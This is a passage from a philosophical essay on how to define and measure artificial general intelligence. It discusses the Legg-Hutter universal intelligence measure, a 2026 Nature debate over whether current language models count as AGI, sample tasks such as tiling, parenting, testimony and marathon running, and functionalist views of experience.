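Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence and want their measure to reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for their formula.

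Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, scores very low on the measure, as a narrow system should. It does well in only one environment, and that environment has little weight.

But the weights also make complicated environments nearly irrelevant. One 10-bit environment counts as much as 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, 100-bit environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A faithful simulation of family life would take a very long program, so an agent's success there would hardly affect its score.

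The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose that environment A takes 5 bits and environment B takes 8. One agent earns 0.5 in A and 0 in B, and another earns 0 in A and 1 in B. Considering only these two environments, the agent that is good at A scores four times as high. On a different machine, A might take 8 bits and B 5, and the agent that is good at B would score 16 times as high.

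Legg and Hutter expected such differences to be small for reasonable machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large they can be. For any agent that a program can describe, they can choose a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as they like. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that provides no further reward once the agent departs from its usual behaviour. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a natural one that everyone should use.

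A usable test is also hard to build because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Legg and Hutter showed that an average over an unlimited range of tasks can be defined precisely. But without a list of everything a human can do, somebody has to choose weights that determine how much each task counts. Someone who cares about nursing would want different weights from someone who cares about short computer programs.

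### The exchange in *Nature*

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that general intelligence doesn't require completeness. Erika Johnson, reporting for UC San Diego, quotes Chen's reply to people who expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem: "no individual human can do that". Chen and his co-authors ask for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them).

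They sort the evidence into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They think leading language models have reached the expert level and are therefore already AGI.

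This is a good reply to anyone who denies that a machine has general intelligence because of one thing it can't do, since a surgeon who can't read music is still generally intelligent. But the reply doesn't support premise 8, because it replaces "everything a human can do" with something much narrower. A system could be broad and deep in this sense and still be unable to do many things that most people can.

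Chen and his co-authors compare AI with an individual, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. A system that could do everything people can collectively do would be closer to artificial superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes as more capable than large organisations of people.

Philosophers discussed the comment in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, where Daniel Story called its treatment of the body inconsistent. The comment starts from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling movement. But Chen and his co-authors dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Story replies that their own definition is centred on humans.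 He says a disembodied alien might be intelligent but wouldn't be an AGI by that definition.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their *Nature* reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the term "AGI". Citing Legg and Hutter, they say it originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. But there was hardly a single original standard to weaken. A survey from two decades ago had already collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

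They are more convincing when they say that success on benchmarks isn't enough to show general intelligence, because developers can train for the tests. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes a similar view and adds that computers have outperformed people at narrow tasks for decades without anyone calling them AGI. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite Eloundou and colleagues for the claim that AI can reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but that study estimated which tasks a model could help workers do in half the time and didn't test reliability.

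The same output can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly. In an experiment on news sources, language models' reliability ratings often matched people's, but the models used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

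That is a useful warning about matching scores. But the difference showed up in the models' behaviour, so it is at least as strong a reason to improve behavioural tests as to look inside the system. Legg and Hutter, whose definition Quattrociocchi and colleagues invoke, explicitly don't care how an agent gets its results.

### Four cases

Particular activities make the readings easier to compare. The table gives a rough idea of which readings include each one.

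| | Computer work | Paid work | Checkable tasks | Learning | Whole of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar trade in a month | No | For paid trainees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raising a child | No | Only paid childcare | In parts | In parts | Yes |
| Giving testimony | No | Only expert witnesses | Accuracy only | No | Yes |
| Running a marathon | No | Only professionals | Yes | No | Yes |

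A fair test of learning a trade could give people and robots with no experience of tiling the same tools, instruction and month of practice, then have experienced tilers judge the finished bathrooms without knowing who had done which. The hard part is making sure that the trade is unfamiliar. Krakauer cites Chollet's point that enough training data can produce a skill without any general reasoning ability. A model may have been trained on every tiling manual, and developers could train for tiling once it became a known test, so the testers would need a new trade each time.

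The length of the test can also decide which agent scores higher. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn. Another earns 0.2 per turn while it explores for 80 turns, then 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the quick agent leads by about 90 points to 36, but the explorer overtakes it after 640 turns. Similarly, a one-month test might favour an apprentice who would be the worse tiler after a year.

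A customer who wants a bathroom can treat a robot and a person as doing the same thing if their results are equal, but equal results show that the robot learns as well as the person only if both started from a similar level.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but concedes that flaws in benchmarks don't prove this. One reason it gives is that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could supply the training data. The lack of data would be a serious obstacle for a system that learns only from records. But apprentices learn largely by practising, and a robot might learn that way too.

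A benchmark could score some parts of raising a child, such as whether the summer plan fits everyone's calendar. But raising a child takes nearly 20 years, and nobody can find out how the same child would have turned out with other parents. People also disagree about what turning out well means. A study could compare averages across many families, but only if machines raised a large number of children for their entire childhood.

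If the results were equal anyway, the machine would have shown that it can protect, teach and comfort a child. It still wouldn't be the child's father, but neither would an excellent neighbour who did the same things. That part of parenthood is a relationship between particular people, not an ability, so lacking it doesn't show that the machine is less capable.

To score testimony, researchers could show people and AI systems the same staged robbery and ask them what happened. They should give credit for admitting ignorance, since the experiment on news sources suggests that models may be too confident when evidence is thin. In court, a witness also vouches for the account and can be punished for lying. A security camera may record a robbery better than any bystander, but it doesn't testify. Similarly, an AI's report could be as useful to the court as a witness's account without being testimony.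 Changing the law to let AI systems testify would not change their abilities.

Running a marathon has a clear score, the time taken to cover 42.195 kilometres. A car can cover the distance faster, but that doesn't count as running a marathon because the rules specify the means as well as the distance. A two-legged robot that ran the course would have a stronger claim. It would have done what human runners do if the point is to run the course on two legs, but if the point is to keep going despite pain, it would also have to feel pain.

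### Performance and experience

Legg and Hutter deliberately measure only performance. They discuss two philosophers' thought experiments: Ned Block's machine, which passes for a person by looking up every reply in a huge table, and John Searle's man, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter would still credit either kind of system with high intelligence if it succeeded across enough environments. If understanding improves performance, their measure already reflects it, and if it has no measurable effect, it is irrelevant to their purpose. They say the same about consciousness and emotion, but add that this doesn't mean such things don't exist.

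Functionalists in the philosophy of mind take the bolder view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes someone wince, worry and want it to stop. On this view, a robot with the right internal organisation would really be in pain near the end of a marathon. Because the role includes what happens inside the system, a functionalist can deny that a look-up table feels anything, even if all its replies are right.

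Opponents of functionalism deny that playing the role of pain is enough for being pain. They think a system could do and say everything a suffering runner does without feeling anything. A functionalist may answer that if nothing in the system's behaviour or organisation could reveal the difference, it is unclear what the difference is. Opponents reply that people know from their own case what pain is like, and that a description of its role leaves this out.

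Chen and his co-authors say that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. Tim Maudlin replies at Daily Nous that people also know they are dealing with other humans, who probably produce the behaviour in a similar way. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations.

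The look-up table is physically impossible, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different 100-word messages. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because the example shows that correct output and intelligence are different things.

Functionalists and their opponents can agree about every benchmark score and still disagree about whether a system feels anything, so a rising curve can't settle that question, however many tasks it covers. A forecaster who predicts AI that can do everything a human can do could limit the claim to performance, but some tasks would still have no agreed score. To include what people experience, the forecaster would also need a theory of experience.
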